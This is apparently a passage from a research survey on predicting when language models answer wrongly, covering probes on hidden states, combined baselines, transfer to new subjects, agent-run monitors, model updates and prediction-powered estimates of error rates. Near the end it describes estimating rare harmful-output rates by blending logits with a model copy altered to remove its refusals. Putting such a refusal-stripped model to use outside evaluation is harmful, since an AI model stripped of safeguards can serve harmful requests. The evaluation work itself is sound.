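Follow-up questions predicted errors much better than the self-probe on the two open-ended datasets and clearly worse on hate speech. A single follow-up about confidence scored 0.78 to 0.92 on the open-ended datasets. The self-probe may have been a weak baseline on those datasets because it read the hidden state at only one token. Jang and colleagues found that a model's hidden states become more informative after it reads a request to judge the answer, so a probe placed after such a request might have narrowed the gap.

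The results were much weaker on closed models. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, follow-up questions scored 0.68 to 0.71 on the same two open-ended datasets, and agreement between repeated answers scored 0.66 to 0.72. Follow-up questions did better on school mathematics (0.73 to 0.77) and competitive programming (0.68 to 0.79), where agreement was close to chance.

Follow-up questions can in principle detect errors specific to the target, because the target computes the replies, and an observer has no access to that computation. Sam and colleagues gave GPT models hidden instructions to answer wrongly or to insert bugs into code, and trained classifiers to tell these versions from normal ones. The classifiers were right 87% and 93% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and at least 99% of the time on code.

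### Adding hidden states to a combined baseline

Beating each cheap signal separately isn't enough, since several weak signals together may do as well as the probe. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, put the cheap signals into one baseline S, added hidden states H, and measured the gain:

Δ = AUROC(S + H) − AUROC(S)

The experiments used self-probes on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with two cybersecurity tasks. In the first, the prompt gave the name and description of an attack technique or software weakness, and the model had to recall its catalogue identifier. An answer counted as wrong only if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist, so a real identifier for the wrong entry didn't count as an error. Qwen got 8.0% of its 8,664 usable answers wrong, and Llama got 3.8% of its 8,810 wrong. The second task was a multiple-choice test with about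 1,750 questions, and each model got between 18% and 19% of them wrong.

The baseline had five blocks of information:

- the identity of the answer, meaning the identifiers produced or the letter chosen
- its surface form, such as length and layout
- the text of the answer
- token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers, plus stated confidence on the identifier task
- the text of the prompt

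Li and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to each block and another to combine the five scores. They then added a sixth score, from a logistic regression on the hidden states at about 70% of the model's depth, and refitted the combination. They used the same training and test sets with and without the sixth score.

| Task and model | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
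| Identifiers, Qwen | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Identifiers, Llama | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |
| Multiple choice with full response, Llama | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 |

All the gains are statistically significant, and they are largest where the probe alone scores lowest. On the identifier task, hidden states alone reached 0.94 and 0.91 but added almost nothing, because the baseline was nearly perfect. For Qwen, a classifier given only the identifiers in the answer scored 0.9826. The same identifiers could appear in training and test answers, so the classifier could memorise the fabricated ones. When Li and colleagues divided Qwen's identifiers into five groups and tested on each in turn, the baseline fell to 0.8094 and the gain from hidden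 states rose to 0.0285.

The last two rows show how an incomplete baseline inflates the gain. At first, the text block for multiple choice contained only the chosen option. Llama usually explained its choice, and once the baseline included that explanation, the gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387. For Qwen, which typically answered with a single letter, the gain hardly changed. Llama's remaining gain is useful. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers with 200 errors, the 100 answers ranked riskiest would include about 64 errors instead of about 57.

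Most of the baseline's predictive power on multiple choice came from token probabilities and repeated answers. Without these signals, Qwen's baseline dropped to 0.5684 and the gain from hidden states rose to 0.257. Users of closed models often can't see token probabilities, so they would have a weaker baseline than Li and colleagues did. But the hidden states in this experiment came from the target model itself, and an observer model's may contain less of the information that the missing probabilities would have provided. The gains in the table therefore can't be used as estimates for observer probes.

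More complex ways of reading the hidden states didn't help much. On the identifier task, rewriting each identifier as a separate statement about whether it exists raised the AUROC of Qwen's hidden states alone from 0.9438 to 0.9780, but the gain over the baseline was still only 0.0043. On multiple choice, replacing the logistic regression with a neural network reduced Qwen's gain from 0.0289 to 0.0045.

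### How much of the signal is output confidence?

A model computes its output probabilities from its hidden states, so a probe may largely reproduce a number that the model already provides. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tested this with self-probes on fourteen models. The probes predicted the model's loss on each token of ordinary text, which is high when the model gave that token a low probability. Controlling for the model's highest output probability and the overall size of the hidden state removed 60.3% of the correlation between probe and loss on average, and between 44% and 76% in individual models.

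That percentage doesn't apply directly to wrong answers. Loss is calculated from the output probabilities, so it should overlap heavily with confidence. A more relevant test used probes trained on Wikipedia text to find errors in question answering. When they flagged a fifth of the answers, the probes caught about one in eight of the confident errors that output confidence had missed. The signal left after the controls also varied between models. In the Llama family, it remained in a 1-billion-parameter model but nearly disappeared in the 3B and 8B versions.

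For an observer probe, the corresponding control is the observer's own output probability. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses a version of this control for a self-probe on medical questions. The researchers give the model a yes-or-no prompt about an answer and record both the hidden state and the probability of "Yes". Because both signals come from the same prompt, any difference in accuracy comes from the choice of signal.

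### A fair comparison

A fair study would apply Li and colleagues' design to an observer and a closed target. If the prediction uses only the question, the baseline should combine the question's words, a good text embedding, the task type and the observer's confidence in its own answer. If the prediction also uses the target's answer, the baseline should add the answer's text, the target's stated confidence, agreement between repeated answers, replies to follow-up questions, and the observer's probabilities for the answer. The researchers would train this baseline on the same graded answers as the probe, with an equally capable classifier, and then add the observer's hidden states.

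The test questions should come from the same task types as the training questions but share no documents, names or identifiers with them. The study should report the gain within each task type as well as overall, and should grade more than one run of the target. When Lee repeated all 4,116 combinations of model and question with identical settings and no deliberate randomness, 5.37% of the grades changed, so a gain of a few thousandths could easily depend on which run the researchers graded.

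The comparison should also account for cost. Zhao and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter open model scores an action in 0.12 to 0.16 seconds on one mid-range data-centre chip, and they expect this to be cheaper than sampling the target again. Follow-up questions may need hundreds of calls. The study should therefore give each method the same budget per answer and count how many of the target's errors a reviewer finds in the first hundred answers checked.

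## Does the prediction hold for new subjects, longer tasks and updated models?

A probe is trained on questions the target has already answered, but an auditor may want to use it on a different subject, on tasks that take the target dozens of steps, or on a newer version of the target. Most published tests of these changes use self-probes. Observer probes have been tested directly on new subjects a few times, but apparently never on long tasks or on a closed model before and after an update.

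### New subjects

In direct tests of observer probes, Zhu and colleagues' probes transferred poorly between benchmarks, and the average AUROC of Varshney and colleagues' router fell to 0.637 on an exam left out of training. Studies of self-probes have varied the subject more systematically, and their results suggest why transfer is hard.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained self-probes for six open models on TriviaQA and tested them on five other question sets. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on text embeddings of the questions, using the same graded answers. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

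| Test questions | Self-probe | Text embedding |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (the training subject) | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GSM8K (school-level word problems) | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The text embedding was slightly better on trivia but worse on almost everything else, probably because it had learned which trivia topics each model was bad at. An observer probe, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues didn't test, is somewhere between the methods in the two columns. Like a text embedding, its hidden states contain nothing from the target, but they come from a language model and may reflect an attempt to recall the same facts.

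Neither method worked on GSM8K. Hidden states can carry a usable signal there, since self-probes trained on GSM8K reached 0.72 to 0.78 in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, though on different models. The trivia probes became reliable with as few as 160 training questions, but their AUROC on GSM8K stayed near chance even with tens of thousands.

A probe trained on mathematics also does badly on other subjects. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained self-probes on the last token of a model's written solution. On new mathematics problems, the probes scored 0.956 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.737 for Qwen2.5-7B. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the same probes scored 0.54 and 0.55. Probes trained on ARC-Challenge itself scored 0.63 to 0.69, but that range excludes the 3B model's score on held-out questions, which fell to 0.54 from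 0.63 in cross-validation. The 3B model's mathematics probe did just as well, so only the 7B model shows a clear loss from changing the subject.

A more flexible probe also transfers poorly to new datasets. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) inserts a few trainable vectors into the model's input and trains them together with the probe, leaving the model unchanged. On TriviaQA, this raised the AUROC for Qwen3-8B from 0.762 to 0.856. Using Gemma 3 12B, Mrykhin and Malykh also trained probes on two of three datasets (TriviaQA, GSM8K and the medical exam MedQA) and tested them on the third. Linear probes scored 0.51 to 0.57, and PEP scored 0.52 to 0.63.

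Mrykhin and Malykh also ran an observer test, in which they trained a detector on each model's own TriviaQA answers and applied it to other models' answers. A detector generally did best on answers from its own model. But whichever model wrote the answers, the best detector was usually the one on Qwen3-32B, the largest model. This agrees with the transfer between models that Obeso and colleagues and Jang and colleagues found. However, Mrykhin and Malykh never changed the model and the subject together, as an auditor with a new workload might have to.

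How well a probe transfers also depends on the model it reads. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) moved self-probes between three datasets without retraining and measured how far their accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the more common grade. The Llama probes kept 81% of this margin (15.2 percentage points, down from 18.9), while the Gemma and Qwen probes lost all of theirs. Someone choosing an observer should therefore test each candidate on a subject left out of training, since the best observer on familiar questions may not be the best on new ones.

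One reason for these failures is that the same hidden-state feature can indicate an error in one dataset and a correct answer in another. *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (2026) selected hidden-state features in Gemma-3 that had a consistently strong link to errors, regardless of direction. Only 10.7% of them had the same direction of link across all the medical sources. The study's best AUROCs were about 0.69 on medical questions and 0.81 on reading comprehension, but probes trained on one of these tasks and tested on the other averaged near chance.

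### What a probe learns about distant questions

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy. They fine-tuned ten open models, together with a linear probe, on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic, then tested them on topics left out of training. Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy.

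The prediction turned out to combine two signals. One is accuracy, which Yax and colleagues define as the probability the model gives to the correct option. The other is output consistency, which measures how far the model concentrates its probability on a single option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − H(p) / log M

Here H(p) is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options, a measure of how spread out they are. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 otherwise.

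The predictions followed accuracy on questions similar to the training data, but followed consistency on more distant ones. For example, models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy well on other arithmetic questions, but their predictions tracked consistency more closely on science and medicine. A predictor that follows consistency assigns a low risk of error to questions on which the model confidently chooses the wrong option.

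Yax and colleagues compare the accuracy signal to what an outsider could learn by watching the model's past results. An observer probe can learn this signal from graded answers, but the signal fails to transfer. The signal that does transfer comes from the model's own answer probabilities, while the observer has access only to its own probabilities. On a distant subject, an observer probe may therefore measure how sure the observer is, which helps only to the extent that both models find the same questions hard. No experiment has tested this directly, but it fits the poor transfer that Zhu and colleagues found.

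### Longer tasks

An agent may spend dozens of steps on one task, reading files, editing code and running tests. It may fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next. A risk score can help people decide which tasks to give the agent, or whether to stop an attempt that is going wrong. The second use requires a score that separates successful and failed attempts at the same task.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two bugs in Django, a web framework. An agent tried each bug ten times, fixing one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor scores every run by its bug's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, and ignores what happens during the run. Pairing each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes gives 100 pairs. In 82 pairs the two runs are of different bugs,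 and the predictor orders 81 of those correctly. The other 18 pairs are ties because both runs are of the same bug, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) / 100, or 0.90, even though the predictor can't distinguish between runs of the same bug.

In general,

pooled AUROC = w · within-task AUROC + (1 − w) · cross-task AUROC

where w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task and the same agent. In the Django example, w is 0.18. In a set of 500 tasks with ten attempts each, it was about 0.0007, so within-task performance had almost no effect on the pooled score.

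The table gives results for about 80,000 coding runs by three Llama-3 models. The predictors in the first four rows use the agent's visible messages and actions up to a given turn.

| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| The task's failure rate only | 0.945 | 0.500 |

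On runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 for the first twenty turns. Published monitoring systems did little better. One of them, EarlyEval, scored between 0.45 and 0.52 over the first five steps and was still under 0.58 at the end of the run. An outsider could apply these systems to a closed agent because they need only its visible actions.

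Access to the agent's hidden states hardly helped. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained self-probes on two open agents after one, three, five and ten turns, and the average within-task AUROCs were 0.513 and 0.509. For the first agent, Laguna-XS.2, the data ruled out values of about 0.554 or more. The hidden states identified a task's software project almost perfectly, which can raise a pooled score without separating runs of the same task. Because these were the acting models' own states, an observer reading the same early turns is unlikely to do much better, although nobody seems to have tried it.

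Failures were also harder to predict in stronger agents. Across 17 models, within-task AUROC fell as capability rose (rank correlation −0.66), from 0.832 for the weakest model to 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The models also differ in other ways, but an auditor of a leading closed agent should expect an AUROC near the low end of this range.

An observer may detect errors better if it reads the whole solution, but the evidence is weak. Yuan and colleagues had models solve each of 50 mathematics problems five times, then compared their self-probe's scores for right and wrong solutions to the same problem. In four ordinary models, the wrong solutions had higher average risk scores, by 0.05 to 0.24. In a model trained for long reasoning, the difference went the other way and was not statistically significant. Only 13 to 24 problems per model had both right and wrong solutions.

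Predicting which tasks are hard is already useful. The success rates of the two open agents on the same 500 coding tasks correlated at 0.863. With a limit of two million tokens, an agent solved 53 tasks by trying them in turn. It solved about 167 when the tasks were ordered by another model's success rate divided by the expected token use, close to the 173 possible with its own success rates. The figures for token use came from the agent's complete records, which a new user wouldn't have. On a different collection of tasks, using another model's results was worse than starting with no information (46 tasks solved against 52.5).

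Stopping bad runs early was much less useful. One method updated its estimates of success after each attempt and used them to choose tasks. Adding a monitor to this method made no significant difference. Simulations suggested that a monitor would need a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93 to help.

### From open agents to closed ones

Researchers who can't look inside a closed agent might test several error-detection methods on an open one and use the best one. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the method that is best on open models is also best on closed ones. The researchers gave models a screenshot and an instruction and recorded where each would click. The closed models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Eight detection methods, including stated confidence and agreement between repeated clicks,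 worked on both open and closed models.

For each model and dataset, the group ranked the eight methods by AUROC. They then compared an open 72-billion-parameter model's rankings with each closed model's rankings on the same dataset. The average rank correlation over twelve comparisons was 0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.219 to 0.373. Among four open models, rankings of the same eight methods had an average correlation of 0.616, so the shorter list of methods doesn't explain the low correlation with closed models.

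Closed models also differ widely from each other on this measure. The average correlation between rankings within the closed group was only 0.127, though this figure mixes datasets as well as models. On one easy dataset, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.966 for Gemini, 0.556 for GPT-5.4 and 0.524 for Claude. An auditor would therefore have to repeat the comparison for each closed model.

This experiment tested single clicks, not long tasks, and none of its eight methods was an observer probe, so it doesn't show that observer probes fail on closed models. In the routing experiments, they could work well there. Still, this experiment is a reason not to choose between an observer probe and a cheaper method based only on results from open models.

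### Updated models

Updating a closed model, like changing its hidden instructions, doesn't change a question-only probe's scores until someone grades the new version's answers and refits the probe. If the update makes every kind of question a little easier, the probe may still rank questions as well as before, but its predicted error rate will be too high. If the update fixes some kinds of error and introduces others, the ranking will also get worse.

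Suppose the old version got 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and the new version gets 100 wrong, of which 60 are old errors and 40 are new. Flagging all 200 old errors would catch 60 of the 100 current errors, with 140 false alarms and an AUROC of 0.72. A probe trained on the old answers identifies the old errors less accurately than this, although it may catch some of the 40 new errors if they fall on questions that look difficult. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no single signal works generally for finding the questions on which an update makes a model worse.

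No published study appears to have trained an observer probe on one version of a closed model and tested it on the next. The closest evidence involves different models. Rathmayr and colleagues' answer-reading probe lost little accuracy on models left out of its training data, and *Generalized Correctness Models* reported a similar result for fine-tuned predictors. Varshney and colleagues' best observer predicted the errors of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 about equally well, but it was trained on labels from each model. Because they sent both models the same 14,469 questions, the probe could be trained on GPT-5.2's results and tested on GPT-5.4's without collecting new answers.

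### Too few errors to learn from

Refitting a probe after an update requires examples of the new version's errors, and strong models make few on simple tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. Each model tried every prompt six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time, so each gave roughly 65 to 130 wrong answers out of 3,264.

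Many of those errors are inconsistent. The prompts come in 136 families of four close variants. The best five models could solve at least one variant in every family, but their average chance of getting all four variants right on four tries each was 85.8%. A question-only probe will predict such errors poorly, because close variants have similar hidden states.

The errors come from even fewer distinct questions. Across all 18 models, 5,552 wrong answers came from 1,492 combinations of model and prompt. On average, a model answered incorrectly in about 3.7 of six tries on each prompt it got wrong at least once. If the best models' errors cluster in the same way, each model's 65 to 130 wrong answers come from about 18 to 35 prompts. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so an observer would also need to read images.

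Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed, so ordinary easy questions would probably produce even fewer errors, while harder work produces more. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues could train on 160 questions partly because they chose datasets on which their models often failed. For a target that is wrong 2% of the time, 160 questions would contain about three errors. Milios and Pal's method of adapting a router with ten labelled problems would also be of little use for such a target, which has an 82% chance of answering all ten correctly.

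An auditor who wanted 1,000 errors from such a target would have to grade about 50,000 answers. If the grader wrongly rejected just 1% of the correct answers, about a third of the answers labelled as errors would be correct.

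## Can the probe's scores be turned into an error rate?

When a target rarely fails, training a new probe can take tens of thousands of graded answers, but estimating how often the target fails takes far fewer. If the true error rate is 20%, the error rate in a random sample of 200 graded answers will usually be within 5.5 percentage points of it. A probe's scores can make that estimate somewhat more precise, but they can't replace the grading, because a new workload or an update to the target can make the scores miscalibrated.

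### When the ranking survives and the rate doesn't

Suppose a target model answers every question in the easier half of a workload correctly and has a 40% chance of error on each question in the harder half. Its overall error rate is 20%. A probe that gives every easier question a score of 0 and every harder one 0.4 is perfectly calibrated. Its average score is 0.2, which matches the error rate, and its AUROC is 0.81.

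The provider then releases an update that halves the chance of error on every question, so the error rate falls to 10%. The old probe's average score is still 20%, twice the true rate. Its AUROC falls only to 0.78, so a reviewer who uses the scores to decide which answers to check would notice little difference.

### How much real targets differ

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is an independent firm's test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model may decline to answer, and the firm's "hallucination rate" measures how often it guesses wrongly instead:

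hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported the rate as 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. A month earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5.

These figures leave out the questions a model answered correctly, so they aren't error rates over all questions. Multiplying the hallucination rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the share of all questions answered wrongly. The table does this for the models whose accuracy was published by the firm or can be calculated from its other figures.

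| Model | Question set | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September | 59% | 92% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 63% | 51% | 19% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September | 50% | 15% | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 48% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 58% | 11% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 65% | 50% | 17% |

On the October questions, Claude Opus 5.5 gave more correct answers and more wrong answers than either Gemini model, because it guessed more often. An observer may recognise obscure questions that are likely to be hard for all three models. But the question doesn't indicate whether a particular target will guess or decline, so a question-only probe can learn this only from that target's graded answers.

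An observer that reads the target's answers has an advantage here because it can detect when the target declines to answer, though much simpler software could do the same. It must still judge the answers the target does give. Excluding partly correct answers, about 7% of Carbon's attempts were wrong, compared with about 21% of Opus's.

The halving in the earlier example is also realistic. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by only 4 points. The share of all questions answered wrongly therefore fell by half, from about 38% to 19%. Hallucination rates can also change quickly. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after a week, and *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 60% to 54%.

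A new workload can have an equally large effect. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported a 15% hallucination rate for that model in September. For the October version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were public or had become too easy, revised faulty ones and added others. Argon's rate dropped to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's only went from 51% to 50%. An auditor who measured the effect of these changes on GPT-6 Astra would have learned almost nothing about their effect on Argon.

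### Correcting the average with graded answers

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a way to combine a few graded answers with many predictions. For an error rate, the estimate is:

rate = mean score on N ungraded answers + mean of (label − score) on n graded answers

The label is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The first term is the average of the probe's scores, and the second measures how far off the scores are and corrects for it. The resulting confidence intervals are valid however good or bad the predictor is, and a better predictor makes them narrower.

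The example from before the update shows where the extra precision comes from. The workload has 10,000 ungraded answers, half of them to harder questions, and the auditor grades another 200 at random. By chance, 110 of the 200 are answers to harder questions, and 44 of those 110 are wrong. The graded answers alone suggest an error rate of 22%. The probe's mean score on them is also 0.22, so the correction is zero, and the estimate is the mean score on the 10,000, which is 20% and reflects the workload's mix of questions rather than the sample's.

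The size of the benefit depends on how much of the variation in the labels the probe explains. With an error rate of 20%, the labels have a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The probe's scores have a variance of 0.04, a quarter of that, which leaves 0.12 unexplained. The standard errors are:

graded answers alone: √(0.16 / 200) = 0.028

with the probe: √(0.04 / 10,000 + 0.12 / 200) = 0.025

With the probe, the standard error falls from 2.8 to 2.5 percentage points. The auditor would have had to grade 265 answers to get the same precision without it. Even if the probe scored an unlimited number of answers, the estimate would only be as precise as one from 267 graded answers.

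Most real probes would save less. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for the reviewer with 1,000 answers, a calibrated probe with an AUROC of 0.834, which Zhu and colleagues reached on trivia, explains about 27% of the variance. With that probe, 200 graded answers give an estimate as precise as about 273 would without it. At the AUROC of 0.643 they reached on exam questions, the probe explains about 4% of the variance, and the 200 answers are equivalent to about 209. So a probe that nearly doubles the number of errors a reviewer finds in the first hundred answers may barely improve the precision of the estimated overall error rate.

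### Using an outdated probe

After the update, the probe's scores are too high by 0.10 on average, so the correction term is about −0.10 and the estimate comes out at the correct 10%. But the old probe no longer makes the estimate more precise, since the standard error is 2.1 points with or without it.

*PPI++* (2023) addresses this weakness, since inaccurate predictions can make the original method's intervals wider than those from graded answers alone. It multiplies the scores by a weight λ in both terms:

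rate = λ · mean score on N ungraded answers + mean of (label − λ · score) on n graded answers

At λ = 0, the formula doesn't use the probe, and at λ = 1 it is the original method. The graded answers determine the best value, which here is about 0.5. This value turns the outdated score of 0.4 into the correct 0.2, and the 200 graded answers then give about as precise an estimate as 224 would without the probe. So a probe fitted to an old version of the target can still help a little, as long as the auditor grades a sample of the new version's answers.

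The graded answers must be a random sample of the workload. Suppose the auditor grades only answers to the harder questions, because the probe scores them as risky. After the update, 20% of those answers are wrong but their score is 0.4, so the correction is −0.20. The estimated error rate is then 0%, when the true rate is 10%. To grade more of the risky answers, the auditor must choose answers at random with known probabilities and weight the results accordingly.

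The auditor also can't compute the correction from the answers that trained the probe. An ordinary logistic regression's average score on its training answers equals their error rate, so the correction would be zero even if the probe did badly on other answers. Setting some graded answers aside solves this but leaves fewer for training. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) avoids this trade-off by dividing the graded answers into groups and training one predictor for each group on all the others. Every graded answer then gets a score from a predictor that wasn't trained on it. This method gave consistently more precise estimates than holding back part of the data.

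Neither version corrects the grader's mistakes, so they carry over into the estimate.

### Estimating a benchmark score from a few questions

An evaluator can grade questions chosen to represent the whole benchmark instead of a random sample. *Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces REPCORE, a method that chooses these questions using the hidden states of several open models. It estimates a target model's score on the whole benchmark from 10 to 50 questions.

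Ten open models answer every question, and REPCORE records each model's final-layer hidden state at the end of each answer. A small neural network compresses each hidden state into a list of 32 numbers that can be compared across models. Zhang and colleagues train the network to predict whether each answer was right, so that the lists retain information about correctness. They then average the ten lists for each question and group similar questions into clusters. The target answers only the question closest to the centre of each cluster, which represents the rest of that cluster.

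The target then answers only the chosen questions. A simple regression relates its results to x, the share of the ten models that got each question right, and predicts its result on every other question:

predicted result = a + b·x

The final estimate averages the target's results on the chosen questions with the predictions for the rest. Like Milios and Pal's way of adding a new model to a router, this assumes that much the same questions are hard for the target as for other models, and uses a few of the target's results to estimate its overall performance. The hidden states only help choose the questions. REPCORE doesn't need the target's hidden states, so it could be used on a closed model, but all the targets in these experiments came from the same pool of open models as the ten sources.

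On GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems, the average error was 4.7 percentage points with 20 chosen questions and 6.0 with 20 random ones. With 50 questions, it was 3.2 points for chosen questions and 3.7 for random ones. Twenty chosen questions did slightly better than thirty random ones (4.9 points), so choosing the questions reduces the number needed by a useful but modest amount.

Much of this can be done without hidden states. An earlier method that used only the ten models' right and wrong answers had errors of 5.7 and 3.4 points on GSM8K. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, its errors were within 0.2 points of REPCORE's at 10, 20 and 50 questions. REPCORE ranked the targets by accuracy better, with a rank correlation of 0.824 against 0.786 at 20 questions.

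REPCORE also needs the correct answer to every question in the benchmark, because it grades the ten open models on all of them. It can reduce the cost of running an expensive target on an existing benchmark, but it can't estimate the error rate on ungraded questions from customers. Since the chosen questions aren't a random sample, the usual formulas for a confidence interval don't apply to its estimates.

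### What other models' accuracy can supply

Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, show how much of a target's accuracy is common to other models. They tested 27 open and 6 closed image-reading models on tasks such as counting objects and reading charts. They estimated each open model's accuracy on 11 kinds of task in two ways. The first used only a few graded answers for each kind of task. The second moved that estimate toward the other models' average accuracy, and moved it further when there were fewer graded answers. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

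| Graded answers per kind of task | Graded answers alone | Combined with other models' average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 16.3 | 7.0 |
| 15 | 8.7 | 5.8 |

When the auditor had graded only two answers of each kind, using the other models' results reduced the estimate's error by more than two thirds. This advantage shrinks as the auditor grades more answers, because the target's own results become more reliable. An error of 7.5 points is still large for a target that is wrong 10% of the time.

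Kim and Moon also divided the variation in accuracy into three parts. Each kind of task's difficulty across all models accounted for 44%, and each model's overall accuracy accounted for 36%. The remaining 20% was specific to how a given model did on a given kind of task, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. Other models' average accuracy reflects the shared difficulty so well that it correctly predicted, 94% of the time, which of two kinds of task was harder for a given model. But an auditor needs the target's own graded answers to learn its overall accuracy.

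Training on another model's results can therefore make the average predicted accuracy too high or too low. Kim and Moon fine-tuned three open models to predict accuracy, using either the model's own past results or another model's, and tested them on types of tasks not used in training. With the model's own results, the average predictions were within about 2 points of the true accuracy. With another model's results, they were off by 7.5 to 9.1 points, too low when the other model was weaker and too high when it was stronger. An observer probe trained on one target model and applied to another could be off in the same way.

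The probabilities a target gives to its own answers partly reflect its particular strengths and weaknesses. With five ungraded questions of each kind, the average correlation between the two was 0.26. It was 0.46 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Terra, two closed models that return token probabilities when reasoning is off. Other models' probabilities on the same questions had a correlation of about zero with the target's strengths and weaknesses, so an observer couldn't have supplied this signal.

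### Failures too rare to sample

All these methods depend on seeing some of the target's failures. *PERRY* (2025) explains that the intervals for prediction-powered estimates assume the estimate follows a bell curve, which is reliable only in large samples. If a target is wrong 2% of the time, 200 graded answers will contain about four errors, too few to trust that assumption.

Harmful outputs can be much rarer. If an auditor sees no failures in n random attempts, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. So 200 attempts without a failure rule out only rates above about 1.5%, and ruling out rates above one in a million takes about three million such attempts. A probe trained only on attempts without failures would have no failures to learn from.

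A developer can get around this with *logit path extrapolation*, a method from 2026 that uses a less safe version of the same model. Logits are the raw scores that a language model converts into probabilities for the next token. At each token, the method blends the logits of the two versions:

blended logits = α · original + (1 − α) · less safe version

The blend is the original model at α = 1 and the less safe one at α = 0. The developer generates answers at several values of α where harmful answers are common enough to count, then extends the trend to α = 1. In tests, the logarithm of the failure rate was roughly linear in α once the rate was below 50%. For example, if blends at α = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 fail 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time, extending the line to α = 1 gives a predicted failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for the original model.

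The published test used Qwen3-4B and a copy altered to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The researchers took harmful requests that the original model had refused in 100 attempts out of 100 and tried to identify those it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Logit path extrapolation needed up to 30 times fewer attempts than ordinary sampling to do this equally well. But the comparison used AUROC, which measures how well a method ranks requests by risk, so the method could be less accurate at estimating the rates themselves.

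The straight line is an observed pattern that might not hold for other models or behaviours. The method can also miss failures that the less safe version doesn't share. For example, if that version gives harmful instructions directly, while the original model occasionally reveals them in a fictional story, blending in more of the less safe version won't make the stories more common, so the extrapolated rate would be too low.

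An outsider can't apply the method to a closed model because the method needs the target's logits for every possible next token and a less safe version of the same model, and closed services provide neither. An unrelated open model wouldn't be an adequate substitute, since its rare failures may have little in common with the target's.

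## Do findings about the open model's insides hold for the closed one?

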